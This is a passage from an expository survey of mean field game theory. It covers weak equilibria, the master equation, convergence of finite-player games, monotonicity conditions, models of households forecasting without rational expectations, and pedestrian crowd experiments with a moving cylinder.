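Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit*, dispenses with this assumption by using a wider notion of equilibrium. In a *weak mean field equilibrium* the density m(t) may be random. Players respond optimally to what the density has done so far, without knowing what it will do next, and the density must satisfy

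m(t) = the distribution of X(t), given m(s) for all s up to t.

An ordinary equilibrium is a weak one in which m is not random.

When the starting mean is 0, Bardi and Fischer's game with free effort has three ordinary equilibria: everyone runs right, everyone runs left, or everyone stays put. In a weak equilibrium, a coin toss can choose between right and left, either at the start or halfway through the game. If the toss comes halfway, the expected value of the final mean M is zero until then, so running either way brings no expected gain and standing still is optimal. After the toss everyone runs in the chosen direction, and M ends at T/2 or −T/2. Neither path is an ordinary equilibrium, because players who knew the sign of M in advance would have run in that direction from the start.

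In open-loop games, if the costs and the players' motion are regular enough, the weak mean field equilibria are exactly the limits of approximate equilibria. The players can all observe a shared source of randomness, which they can use like a coin toss to coordinate their choices.

### Why one deviation usually gets lost

Lacker's main theorem extends half of this result to closed-loop games. He assumes that players choose their controls from a compact convex set, that the functions defining the costs and the motion are bounded and continuous, and that every player has independent noise in every direction. He also assumes a convexity condition, which holds, for instance, if the speed is linear in the control and the cost is convex in it. Under these assumptions, the crowds of any sequence of approximate closed-loop equilibria converge along a subsequence, and every limit is a weak mean field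 equilibrium. This holds even if players remember everyone's past positions.

His key idea is that few players can be influential at the same time. To see why, suppose that σ = 1, the game lasts one unit of time, and a deviation changes a player's speed by at most 1. The other players keep the same rules, so the deviation alters only that player's equation of motion. By Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about random paths, this has the same effect as reweighting the probabilities of all outcomes by a random factor that comes from that player's noise and has variance at most e − 1, or about 1.72.

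The factors of different players are uncorrelated. When each player in turn deviates alone, the probability of a given event, such as "more than half of the crowd ends on the left", changes by some amount, and the squares of these changes add up to at most 1.72/4, or 0.43. At most 42 players can therefore change the probability by 0.1 or more, however many players the game has. The equilibrium condition holds for every player, and when nearly any one of them deviates alone, the crowd behaves almost as it would have without the deviation.

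For a game of length T, the bound 0.43 becomes (eᵀ − 1)/4. At T = 10 it would allow about 550,000 influential players, so the protection weakens quickly as the game gets longer. Noise hides a deviation only for a limited time. A player who secretly adds 0.1 to their speed moves 0.1 further in one unit of time, while the noise typically moves them by 1. After 10,000 units of time, the extra distance is 1,000, while the noise typically moves them by only 100.

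This is why threats can sustain so many equilibria in the long-run game of Cardaliaguet and Rainer. For example, suppose the players move on a circular track of length 1 with σ = 1. Each player's cost is ½α² for effort plus the average of cos(2πx) over the other players' positions. In the mean field equilibrium nobody steers, the players spread evenly and the cost is 0. A planner would steer everyone slightly toward x = ½, lowering the cost to about −0.025. By Cardaliaguet and Rainer's theorem, every cost from that value up to, but not including, 1 is a limit of equilibrium costs. They add that Lacker's theorem would fail even over a finite period if players could observe each other's controls, because noise would then not hide a deviation.

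Lacker's method gives no rate of convergence and leaves open which weak equilibria closed-loop games can approach. He proves that every ordinary equilibrium is a limit of approximate closed-loop equilibria, but he could not determine whether this holds for weak equilibria like the one with the coin tossed halfway. These gaps matter less if there is only one weak equilibrium, because the finite games' equilibria must all converge to it. Lacker shows that there is only one under Lasry-Lions monotonicity together with convex costs.

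*Large population games with interactions through controls and common noise* (2021) proves a similar theorem for games in which players also react to each other's controls and common shocks affect all players. The limits are "measure-valued" equilibria, in which even the joint distribution of states and controls at a given moment may be random.

### One equation for every possible crowd

A different method gives convergence rates. It uses the *master equation*, which Lions introduced in his lectures at the Collège de France. The value function u(t,x) of the mean field game system is defined for a single forecast of how the population's distribution will evolve. Lions replaced it with U(t,x,m), the lowest expected future cost for a player at x at time t when the population's current distribution is m.

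An equation for U needs a derivative with respect to a distribution. Suppose that the players near y, who make up a small share s of the population, all take a small step v. Then U changes by approximately s·v·DₘU(t,x,m,y), and the function DₘU is the derivative. If U is the population mean z, then DₘU = 1, because it makes no difference who moves. If U is the variance, DₘU = 2(y − z), since a step away from the mean raises the variance more for players who are already far out. Mou, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations*, state the definition in terms of random variables. If ξ has the distribution m and η is a small random displacement, then

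U(law of ξ + η) − U(law of ξ) = E[ DₘU(m,ξ)·η ] + smaller terms.

Now follow U along an equilibrium, so that u(t,x) = U(t,x,m(t)). As time passes, u changes for two reasons: the horizon gets closer, and the crowd moves. With the control cost ½|α|², the players at y move at the speed −∇ₓU(t,y,m), and the noise spreads them out. Put both effects into the HJB equation, and the result is the master equation:

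−∂ₜU − (σ²/2)ΔₓU + ½|∇ₓU|² + ∫ DₘU(t,x,m,y)·∇ₓU(t,y,m) m(dy) − (σ²/2) ∫ div_y DₘU(t,x,m,y) m(dy) = F(x,m),

with U(T,x,m) = G(x,m). The left part is the familiar HJB equation, and the two integrals account for the movement of the crowd.

All the data of this equation are given at time T. Once U is known, the value function at time 0 is U(0,x,m₀), and one can step the Fokker-Planck equation forward, with every player at x moving at velocity −∇ₓU(t,x,m(t)), without having to correct a forecast or adjust an initial guess. Chassagneux, Crisan and Delarue (2014) call U a *decoupling field* in *A probabilistic approach to classical solutions of the master equation*, because it expresses the backward unknown in terms of the forward one. The drawback is that m is now a variable. On a grid with 100 positions, U depends on 99 numbers besides the time and the player's own position.

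In the tracking example only the mean of m matters, and U is a quadratic function:

U = ½Πx² + Λxz + ½Cz² + c.

Its derivative in the distribution is DₘU = Λx + Cz for every y. If we substitute it into the master equation and compare terms, we find that Π satisfies the same Riccati equation as before, and that

Λ′ = Λ(2Π + Λ) + qγ, with Λ(T) = 0.

With q = 1, γ = ½ and T = 2, the best speed at time 0 is −0.96x + 0.34z. This formula holds for every starting mean z, whereas the earlier solution needed a new forecast for each one.

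To construct U in general, one starts a game at time t₀ with distribution m₀, solves the mean field game system, and sets U(t₀,x,m₀) = u(t₀,x). This defines U only if the game has a single equilibrium. The hard part is showing that U varies smoothly with m₀. Chassagneux and colleagues did this for short games, and extended the solution to longer ones whenever they could bound the slope of U. They obtained such a bound under Lasry-Lions monotonicity combined with either convex costs or noise in every direction.

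### Inserting the solution into the finite game

In *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, Cardaliaguet, Delarue, Lasry and Lions (2015) solved the master equation for games with common noise, then used its solution U to settle the convergence problem for a large class of closed-loop games. The players in these games move in a box whose opposite sides connect and have independent noise in every direction. Their costs are smooth in the distribution and satisfy Lasry-Lions monotonicity.

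The next step compares U with the value functions uⁱ of the N players, which solve N coupled equations in Nd dimensions. These equations had resisted earlier attempts because nobody could bound their solutions independently of N. Cardaliaguet and colleagues avoided the need for such bounds by inserting a candidate into the equations. Define

vⁱ(t,x¹,…,xᴺ) = U(t,xⁱ,m⁻ⁱ),

where m⁻ⁱ is the empirical density of everyone except player i. Each other player carries a weight of 1/(N − 1) in m⁻ⁱ, so the effect of player j on player i's candidate is

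∇ⱼvⁱ = DₘU(t,xⁱ,m⁻ⁱ,xʲ)/(N − 1).

The N-player equation for player i contains the sum of ∇ⱼvʲ·∇ⱼvⁱ over all other players j. Substituting the candidates turns this sum into an average over N − 1 players. The average differs from the first integral in the master equation by an error of order 1/N, because player j sees the crowd m⁻ʲ rather than m⁻ⁱ, and these crowds differ in one person out of N − 1. The noise terms add up to the second integral plus N − 1 leftover terms of size 1/(N − 1)². The candidates therefore satisfy the N-player equations up to an error of at most a constant times 1/N.

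A nearly exact solution of these equations is close to the exact one. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that, wherever the players are,

(1/N) Σᵢ |uⁱ − U(t,xⁱ,m)| ≤ C/N.

They also compare the players' equilibrium paths with independent copies that follow the mean field strategy. If the starting positions are independent draws from one distribution, the expected largest gap between a player and their copy is at most C·N^(−1/(d+8)), where d is the dimension of the state. This bound shrinks slowly. In one dimension, halving it takes 512 times as many players. In the tracking example the rule approaches its limit much faster, since the mean's rate of return differs from 0.7071 by about 0.037/(N − 1).

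Monotonicity is needed only to construct U, so the comparison works for any game whose master equation has a smooth solution, including short games without monotone costs. The comparison also explains why a mean field game can be the limit of games in which every player observes all the others. Each other player has an effect of order 1/N on player i's value, and their combined effect depends only on the distribution.

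### Finite games that select an equilibrium

If a mean field game has several equilibria, the master equation has no smooth solution, and the argument fails. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, worked out one such case completely. Each player is in state −1 or 1 and chooses the rate a at which to jump to the other state, at a cost of ½a² per unit of time. At the end, a player in state x incurs a final cost of −Mx, where M is the mean of all players' final states, so players want to finish with the majority.

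In the mean field game, a final mean M is consistent with a starting mean m₀ if

T²M³ + T(2 − T)M|M| + (1 − 2T)M = m₀.

For T = 1 and m₀ = 0.1, which means that 55% of the players start in state 1, there are three solutions:

| Final mean M | Share in state 1 at the end | Average cost per player | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 84% | −0.317 | −0.085 |
| −0.11 | 44% | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| −0.53 | 23% | −0.149 | −0.009 |

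The N-player game, by contrast, has exactly one symmetric equilibrium in full-state rules. Cecchin and colleagues prove that in this equilibrium a player who agrees with the majority of the others never switches. The initial majority therefore keeps its lead, and as N grows the crowd approaches the solution with M = 0.68. The other two solutions of the mean field game are not limits of these equilibria.

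Away from an even split, the value functions differ from their limits by at most C/N and the players' paths by at most C/√N. The constants grow without bound as the population approaches an even split. There the limiting U jumps if the time left is more than ½, because a small majority either way decides where everyone will go. In this game the master equation reduces to a *conservation law* in one variable, the type of equation that describes shock waves. Such equations have many solutions with jumps. Mathematicians usually single out one, the *entropy solution*, and the finite games converge to it.

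Cecchin and colleagues also show that the finite games select the minimiser of the potential. In their model, that equilibrium also has the lowest cost for the players, but finite games don't always select the lowest-cost equilibrium. In Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's game, large finite populations approach the same two outer equilibria as vanishing common noise does, even though the middle one has a lower cost.

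Cecchin and colleagues describe work by Nutz, San Martin and Tan on games in which players decide when to stop. Some mean field equilibria of these games always arise from finite games, some may, and others never do. There are also games with only one mean field equilibrium where some sequences of closed-loop equilibria converge to it and others do not. Players in those examples choose from a finite set of actions, while Lacker's theorem requires a convex set.

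### Displacement monotonicity

Lasry-Lions monotonicity excludes many games in which players like to be near each other, including the tracking example with γ = ½. The alternative condition that Tangpi and Touzi use can cover such games. Let X₁ and X₂ be two random states, related to each other in any way, with distributions m₁ and m₂. The population cost F satisfies *displacement monotonicity* if

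E[ (∇F(X₁,m₁) − ∇F(X₂,m₂))·(X₁ − X₂) ] ≥ 0

for every such pair, and the final cost G must satisfy the same inequality.

In the tracking example ∇F = q(x − γz). Write D for the difference X₁ − X₂. The left side is then

q( E[D²] − γ(E[D])² ) = q( Var(D) + (1 − γ)(E[D])² ).

This is non-negative for every D exactly when γ ≤ 1. (To see that a larger γ fails, let D be a constant.)

Neither Lasry-Lions monotonicity nor displacement monotonicity implies the other. For example, a cost U(x) that has two valleys and does not depend on the population satisfies Lasry-Lions monotonicity, because the integral in that condition is zero. It fails displacement monotonicity, because a cost that does not depend on the population must be convex to satisfy that condition, and the slope of U falls as x increases across the ridge between the valleys.

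The uniqueness proof uses the forward-backward equations dX = −Y dt + σ dW and dY = −∇F dt + Z dW. Take two equilibria with the same starting state and the same noise, and write ΔX and ΔY for the differences between them. The noise cancels in ΔX, and so

(d/dt) E[ΔX·ΔY] = −E|ΔY|² − E[(∇F(X₁,m₁) − ∇F(X₂,m₂))·ΔX] ≤ 0.

The quantity E[ΔX·ΔY] starts at zero, because ΔX does, and the condition on G makes it non-negative at the end. It must therefore be zero throughout, so ΔY = 0 and the two equilibria are the same. The proof doesn't need noise.

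A weaker form of the condition, *displacement semimonotonicity*, lets the left side be negative but no lower than −κE|X₁ − X₂|² for some constant κ. With no final cost, the same proof works as long as T < π/(2√κ). In the tracking example with γ above 1, the smallest possible κ is q(γ − 1). For q = 1 and γ = 2, the bound on T is π/2, about 1.57, which is exactly the length at which that game loses its equilibrium.

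### The theorems of 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians now understand smooth solutions of the master equation fairly well for games in which players react to each other's states. Such solutions exist for short games if the costs are smooth, and for games of any length under either kind of monotonicity, with suitable conditions on the noise. Researchers have recently turned to *mean field games of controls*, in which players also react to each other's speeds. For example, when traders sell a stock, its price falls by an amount that depends on how fast everyone is selling.

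This adds a circular problem at every instant, because each player's best speed depends on the average speed. Suppose the control cost is ½α² + κ·α·ā, where ā is the average speed. A player whose value function has slope p then chooses α = −p − κā. Averaging over the population gives ā = −p̄/(1 + κ), where p̄ is the average slope. If κ = −1, there is no solution unless p̄ = 0. The displacement test, applied to speeds instead of states, gives κ ≥ −1, so its strict version, κ > −1, excludes this case.

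Finding the consistent speeds is harder when the cost depends on the entire joint distribution of states and speeds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls*, assume that exactly one set of consistent speeds exists at each instant. They prove that the master equation has a unique smooth solution for games of any length, under Lasry-Lions monotonicity or a weakened form of displacement monotonicity. In their proof, U inherits the monotonicity of the costs at every earlier time, which prevents it from becoming too steep in m. A solution for a short game can therefore be extended backward, step by step.

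Jackson and Mészáros (2026), in *Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games*, remove the extra hypothesis. Their assumptions all concern the running and final costs, which must be smooth and not grow too fast. From these they deduce that the consistent speeds exist, are unique and vary smoothly. The master equation then has a unique smooth solution for any T if the costs satisfy displacement monotonicity or Lasry-Lions monotonicity. Under displacement semimonotonicity, it has one for T up to a bound that depends on the semimonotonicity constant. Each player needs independent noise in every direction, and common noise is allowed.

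Their proof also reverses the direction of the 2015 argument. Cardaliaguet and colleagues first constructed U from the limit and then inserted it into the finite games. Jackson and Mészáros start with the N-player equations and bound the derivatives of the players' value functions, with bounds on one player's influence on another that shrink as N grows. These estimates, which were missing in 2015, make the value functions compact, and any limit along a subsequence solves the master equation. Since that equation has only one solution, the value functions converge to it.

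Requiring smooth costs still excludes some games. For example, a toll that applies only when the average speed exceeds some threshold has a kink, so U cannot be smooth. In *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) require only that a small change in the distribution causes a proportionally small change in the costs. They define a weak solution of the master equation by integrating against smooth functions, and prove that exactly one exists under either kind of monotonicity, even if players have no noise of their own. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, several other definitions of a non-smooth solution agree with theirs.

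Mou and colleagues cover a wider range of games, but only over short horizons. These include games whose players control the strength of their noise and games in which one major player faces many small ones. As far as they knew, the master equation for players who control their noise was completely open before their paper, even over short horizons. They leave longer horizons to companion papers.

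Explicit rates are also available when each player's rule depends only on the time and that player's own state, as in Lasry and Lions's first note. Lam and Mészáros (2026), in *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls*, prove that such an equilibrium exists and is unique under displacement semimonotonicity, with or without noise, even if the players have different costs. If all players have the same costs and their starting positions come from one distribution without too many extreme values, the average squared gap between their paths and those of the mean field game is at most a constant times 1/√N in up to three dimensions. The typical gap is then at most of order N^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many players. In six dimensions it takes 64 times as many.

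These rates reflect how slowly a random sample comes to resemble the distribution it was drawn from. Convergence can be much faster in particular games. In the tracking example and its long-run version, players who look only at their own state use exactly the mean field rule for every N, and only their cost differs from the limit, by an amount of order 1/N.

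## Players who do not foresee the population's future, 2020–2026

The convergence theorems concern players who know a great deal about one another. In the mean field game system, a player at time 0 already acts on the density m(t,x) at every later time, and the Fokker-Planck equation ensures that this forecast is correct. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, meaning that people form their expectations from the true probabilities of future events. John Muth introduced it in 1961, and Robert Lucas, Thomas Sargent and others made it standard in macroeconomics in the 1970s. A player who chooses the best response to a false forecast behaves rationally but does not have rational expectations. Without common noise, the path of the density is certain, so the assumption means perfect foresight.

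In *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025), the economist Benjamin Moll and the mathematician Lenya Ryzhik propose a version of the theory that drops rational expectations. They note that every mean field game they know of in the mathematical literature makes this assumption implicitly. Huang, Caines and Malhamé had at least suggested how players might come to share a correct forecast, by each working it out in advance.

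### Where the coupling comes from

In the large-population limit, the density follows a definite path and each player is too small to change it. The two equations have to be solved together only under a further assumption, that the density resulting from the players' choices equals the one they forecast. Without that assumption, one can solve the HJB equation backward for any given forecast, then solve the Fokker-Planck equation forward, and stop there.

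The tracking example shows that the loop doesn't require a large population. If players see only their own state, they use the same rule in a two-player game as in the limit, so the equation for the expected mean has conditions at both the initial and final times, whatever N is.

### Forecasts that can be wrong

In Moll and Ryzhik's model, players at time t hold a forecast m̂(s,x;t) of the density at every later time s. They can see the present crowd, so the forecast starts from the true density. After that it moves as they believe the others will move, at some velocity b. With the control cost ½|α|², the equations are

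∂ₛm̂ + ∇·(m̂b) − (σ²/2)Δm̂ = 0, with m̂(t,x;t) = m(t,x),

−∂ₛû − (σ²/2)Δû + ½|∇û|² = F(x,m̂), with û(T,x;t) = G(x,m̂(T,·;t)),

∂ₜm − ∇·(m∇û(t,x;t)) − (σ²/2)Δm = 0, with m(0,x) = m₀(x).

The top two equations describe the forecast and plan that players make at time t for the period from t to T. The bottom one describes how the crowd actually moves. Players follow their plan only for an instant, with velocity −∇û(t,x;t), then observe the crowd again and make a new forecast and plan. Economists call this a *temporary equilibrium*, an idea that goes back to John Hicks and Erik Lindahl in 1939. If b is the velocity that the other players will actually choose, the forecast is correct, each new plan matches the old one, and the equations reduce to the mean field game system.

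One can step the model forward in time if b does not depend on û, that is, if players do not work out the others' best responses. At each time step, one solves for m̂ forward and then for û backward, reads off the speeds, and moves the real crowd on by one step, with no guess to correct. Each step needs its own HJB equation, so a game with 100 time steps needs 100 of them, with half the full length on average, which is about as much work as 50 rounds of best responses. If players believe that the others optimise, b depends on û and one must again guess and correct.

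The simplest belief is that the crowd will stay as it is. In the tracking example, players at time t then expect the mean to remain at z(t), and their best speed is −Π(t)(x − γz(t)). Averaging gives z′ = −(1 − γ)Πz, which one can solve forward from z₀:

z(t) = z₀ · [cosh(√q(T − t)) / cosh(√q·T)]^(1−γ).

This solution exists and is unique for every γ and every horizon. For q = 1 the mean ends at the following values:

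| Game | Correct forecasts | Players expect no change |
|---|---|---|
| γ = ½, T = 2 | 0.46 z₀ | 0.52 z₀ |
| γ = −3, T = 2 | 0.04 z₀ | 0.005 z₀ |
| γ = 2, T = π/2 | no equilibrium unless z₀ = 0 | 2.5 z₀ |
| γ = 2, T = 2 | −2.4 z₀ | 3.8 z₀ |

In the bottom row, the crowd with correct forecasts crosses to the other side, whereas players who expect no change never cross.

The mistake does the players in the first game very little harm. They return to zero more slowly than in equilibrium, which is closer to the planner's path, so the mean contributes 0.198 z₀² to each player's cost instead of 0.209 z₀². A single player who foresaw the true path would reduce their cost by only about another 0.003 z₀². Still, the players always expect the mean to stop moving, so their predictions are wrong in the same direction at every moment until the end.

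Moll and Ryzhik acknowledge that beliefs the modeller specifies from outside may be systematically wrong. They also raise a version of the *Lucas critique*, the objection that people's expectations change when policy does. If a city starts to charge people for standing in a crowded square, visitors will expect others to stay away, but in a model with a fixed b their beliefs do not change.

### Households that forecast interest rates

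Moll's main target is macroeconomics, where he has written about mean field games with Lasry and Lions. In a standard model, households differ in their state, which consists of wealth and earning power. To choose how much to spend, a household needs to know the future interest rate and wage. These depend on the population only through average wealth and average earning power. In the version that Moll and Ryzhik describe, the interest rate is proportional to √(average earning power / average wealth), and the wage to √(average wealth / average earning power).

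Today's averages are not enough to predict future averages. Suppose that average wealth is 100 in two countries. In one, everybody has 100 and spends exactly what they earn. In the other, half the households have 200 and run it down by 10 over the year, while the rest have nothing and cannot borrow. A year later average wealth is 100 in the first country and 95 in the second, where the interest rate has risen from 4% to about 4.1%. A household with rational expectations therefore has to forecast the whole distribution of wealth to forecast one interest rate. If random shocks hit the whole economy, the distribution becomes random, and the household must solve the master equation, which some economists call the "Monster equation".

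Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that the assumption of rational expectations is unrealistic and that economists should replace it. Moll and Ryzhik consider it self-evident that real households and firms do not forecast prices this way. They add that surveys show large disagreements among households and among firms about the future, whereas the standard model gives everyone the same forecast. Solving the master equation is also the best strategy only if everyone else solves it too, because a household that did so while others held simpler beliefs would forecast the wrong distribution.

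In their alternative, each household believes that prices follow some simple random process of their own. The household's value then depends on its wealth, its earning power, the economy's productivity, the interest rate and the wage. This value function solves an ordinary HJB equation in those five variables and time. The density still determines the actual prices, but no household has to forecast it.

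To answer the Lucas critique, Moll and Ryzhik let the beliefs adjust. In the simplest rule, players expect the price p to stay at the average of all the prices they have seen, so their estimate p̂ changes at the rate (p − p̂)/t. Fictitious play uses the same running average, but over replays of a whole game rather than within a single one. An older rule, adaptive expectations, replaces 1/t with a constant rate. Suppose a price is 10 for four years and then 12 for four years. After the eighth year, the average is 11. Under adaptive expectations with a rate of ½ per year, people who had come to expect 10 now expect 11.7. Moll and Ryzhik focus on formulating such models and do not prove that the beliefs become correct.

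### The case for correct forecasts

One of the two main defences of rational expectations is that they serve as a benchmark. A modeller who may choose among the countless ways to be wrong about the future can get many different results from the same cost functions. Requiring the forecast to be correct removes that freedom, and when a policy changes, the new forecast follows from the model. This defence is weaker when a game has several equilibria, because several forecasts are then correct.

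The other defence treats correct forecasts as the end point of learning. Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo (2023) apply it to pedestrians in *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information*. They argue that people can learn from experience how a crowd will move without solving any equations, just as nobody uses the laws of motion to judge where a ball will land, and they expect the theory to apply in familiar circumstances.

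How well this defence works depends on the game. In fictitious play, people play the same game every day and expect each day's crowd to behave like the average of the previous ones. In the tracking game with γ = 2 and T = 2, this leads away from the equilibrium, so players would never learn it this way. Learning also requires playing the game repeatedly, as commuters do but people in a financial crisis usually don't.

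### A cylinder through a crowd

Experiments with pedestrians can test foresight directly. In *Mechanical response of dense pedestrian crowds to the crossing of intruders* (2018), Nicolas, Kuperman and colleagues asked 35 to 40 volunteers to stand close together in gymnasiums in Orsay, France, and Bariloche, Argentina. A staff member hidden inside a cylinder about 70 centimetres wide walked straight through them while cameras about four metres up recorded everyone's movements. The density ranged from 2 to 6 people per square metre, and the researchers averaged over roughly 5 to 15 crossings for each arrangement.

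In France, the volunteers were asked to behave as if they were waiting on an underground platform. When they faced the cylinder, they began to move well before it touched them, stepping almost entirely sideways out of its path and then back in once it had passed. The crowd was therefore thin behind the cylinder, thin or normal in front of it, and dense on both sides. To the sides, movement typically fell to half its peak about one radius beyond the cylinder's edge. When volunteers faced in random directions, the pattern was similar, but the region of movement ahead of the cylinder was smaller.

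In Argentina, the volunteers were told to make way only on contact. Those facing the cylinder still tended to anticipate it a little, but those with their backs to it did not. The cylinder pushed them along, and the crowd piled up in front of it. Grains of sand respond to a moving object in much the same way.

Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players*, compared the crowd that faced the cylinder, at 2.5 people per square metre, with several models:

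- In a simulated layer of grains, the cylinder pushes the grains forward and they accumulate ahead of it. The popular "social force" model, in which people repel one another like particles, has similar features.
- In a model where people avoid the next collision, assuming that everyone keeps their present velocity, a gap does open ahead of the cylinder. But people mostly walk away from it along its path instead of stepping aside.
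- The mean field game produces a thin region in front and behind, dense sides and sideways movement, as in the experiment.

They caution that another collision-avoidance model, or other parameters, might give different results.

The game is the crowd-avoiding one from the quadratic theory, with control cost ½|α|², population cost c·m(x), no final cost, and a prohibitive cost for being inside the cylinder. Players step aside because they compare the costs of whole plans. Suppose the cylinder moves at 0.5 metres a second for 10 seconds. Staying ahead of it costs ½ × 0.25 × 10 = 1.25. Moving half a metre aside in 2 seconds and back again in 2 seconds costs 0.125. Even if the denser spot adds 0.4, the total is 0.525, less than half the cost of staying ahead. A player who looks only at the next collision takes into account the discomfort of the denser spot, but not how long they would have to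 stay ahead of the cylinder.

Bonnemain and colleagues use the steady state, in which the pattern travels along with the cylinder unchanged. If m₀ is the density far away, the solution depends on only two properties of the crowd:

ξ = σ²/√(2c·m₀) and c_s = √(c·m₀/2).

The length ξ is the distance over which the density recovers from a disturbance, and c_s is the speed at which people tend to move. The researchers knew the size and speed of the cylinder, so they had to fit only ξ and c_s, and they chose ξ = 0.15 m and c_s = 0.11 m/s. They compared maps of density and velocity and called the agreement semi-quantitative.

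### Discounting the future

Butano and colleagues asked whether the same game could also describe the other two arrangements. They added a *discount rate* ρ, which multiplies a cost that lies s seconds ahead by exp(−ρs). The HJB equation gains one term:

−∂ₜu − (σ²/2)Δu + ½|∇u|² + ρu = F(x,m).

The time 1/ρ indicates roughly how far ahead players look. With ρ = 0.5 a second, a cost 2 seconds away counts for 37% of its full value. With ρ = 6, a cost half a second away counts for 5%. These are the values they used:

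| Arrangement | ξ | c_s | ρ | Density around the cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the cylinder | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | thin in front and behind, dense at the sides |
| Random directions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | less thin in front, dense at the sides |
| Backs turned, told not to anticipate | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 | dense in front, slightly thin behind |

The middle row is the most demanding test because it keeps the first two numbers and adjusts only ρ. In the bottom row, all three were changed.

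Their analysis also shows how much foresight the pattern requires. When the cylinder is fast compared with c_s, players who do not discount start to move when it is about ξ/c_s seconds away, which is 2 seconds for the facing crowd. Congestion builds up in front of the cylinder if 1/ρ is shorter than that. For the crowd with its back turned, 1/ρ is about 0.17 seconds.

Discounting differs from the false beliefs of Moll and Ryzhik. Discounting players care less about later costs, but they still forecast the whole density correctly, and the two equations remain coupled. People who cannot see the cylinder care about it as much as anyone but lack the information. The review *Modelling vehicle and pedestrian collective dynamics* (2024) notes that all pedestrians at the same place and time follow the same strategy in such a model. In the randomly oriented crowd, however, someone who sees the cylinder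 may stand next to someone who doesn't, and a single ρ can only represent their average.

### How much foresight the match implies

Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo write in *Mean-Field Games Modeling of Anticipation in Dense Crowds* (2024), a short paper on the same experiments, that the sideways movement shows participants had perfect information. The data support the weaker conclusion that people who can see a cylinder coming plan a second or two ahead and accept a brief discomfort to avoid a longer one. The difference between facing and turned crowds makes this hard to doubt, although the instructions changed along with the orientation.

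The match cannot distinguish players who forecast the crowd's whole future by solving the mean field game from players who extrapolate, because both forecasts are correct in a steady state. Players who extrapolate expect the pattern they now see around the cylinder to travel along with it. Once the pattern has settled, they are right, and their best response is the equilibrium strategy. A better test would use a cylinder that stopped or turned halfway, after the volunteers had learned to expect this, because the two kinds of player would then make different forecasts.

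Nicolas, who conceived the experiments and worked on the 2022 comparison, has since moved away from mean field games for this purpose. Raulin-Foissac and Nicolas (2026), in *Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics*, object that mean field games ignore differences between individuals, assume "omniscient pedestrians" and optimise over arbitrarily long times. In their model, each person plans a path a few seconds ahead, and random disturbances that grow with the time ahead blur the plan. Past a certain horizon, a person takes account of the others only as a smeared-out density. The plans would form a Nash equilibrium if there were no disturbances and everyone read the others' plans correctly.

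In their corridor simulations, this horizon shrinks from about 7 seconds in a nearly empty corridor to about 1 second in a crowded one, because more neighbours make the future harder to predict. They tested the model on recordings of people who walked through a standing crowd of up to 1.6 people per square metre. All the simulated walkers got across by paths broadly like the real ones, whereas many walkers in established models ended up in dead ends. This experiment tracked the person crossing, while the cylinder experiment tracked the crowd making way, so the two models have not yet been tested on the same data. In the new model, corridor traffic stops at 2.2 people per square metre, although real crowds still move at 4 or more.
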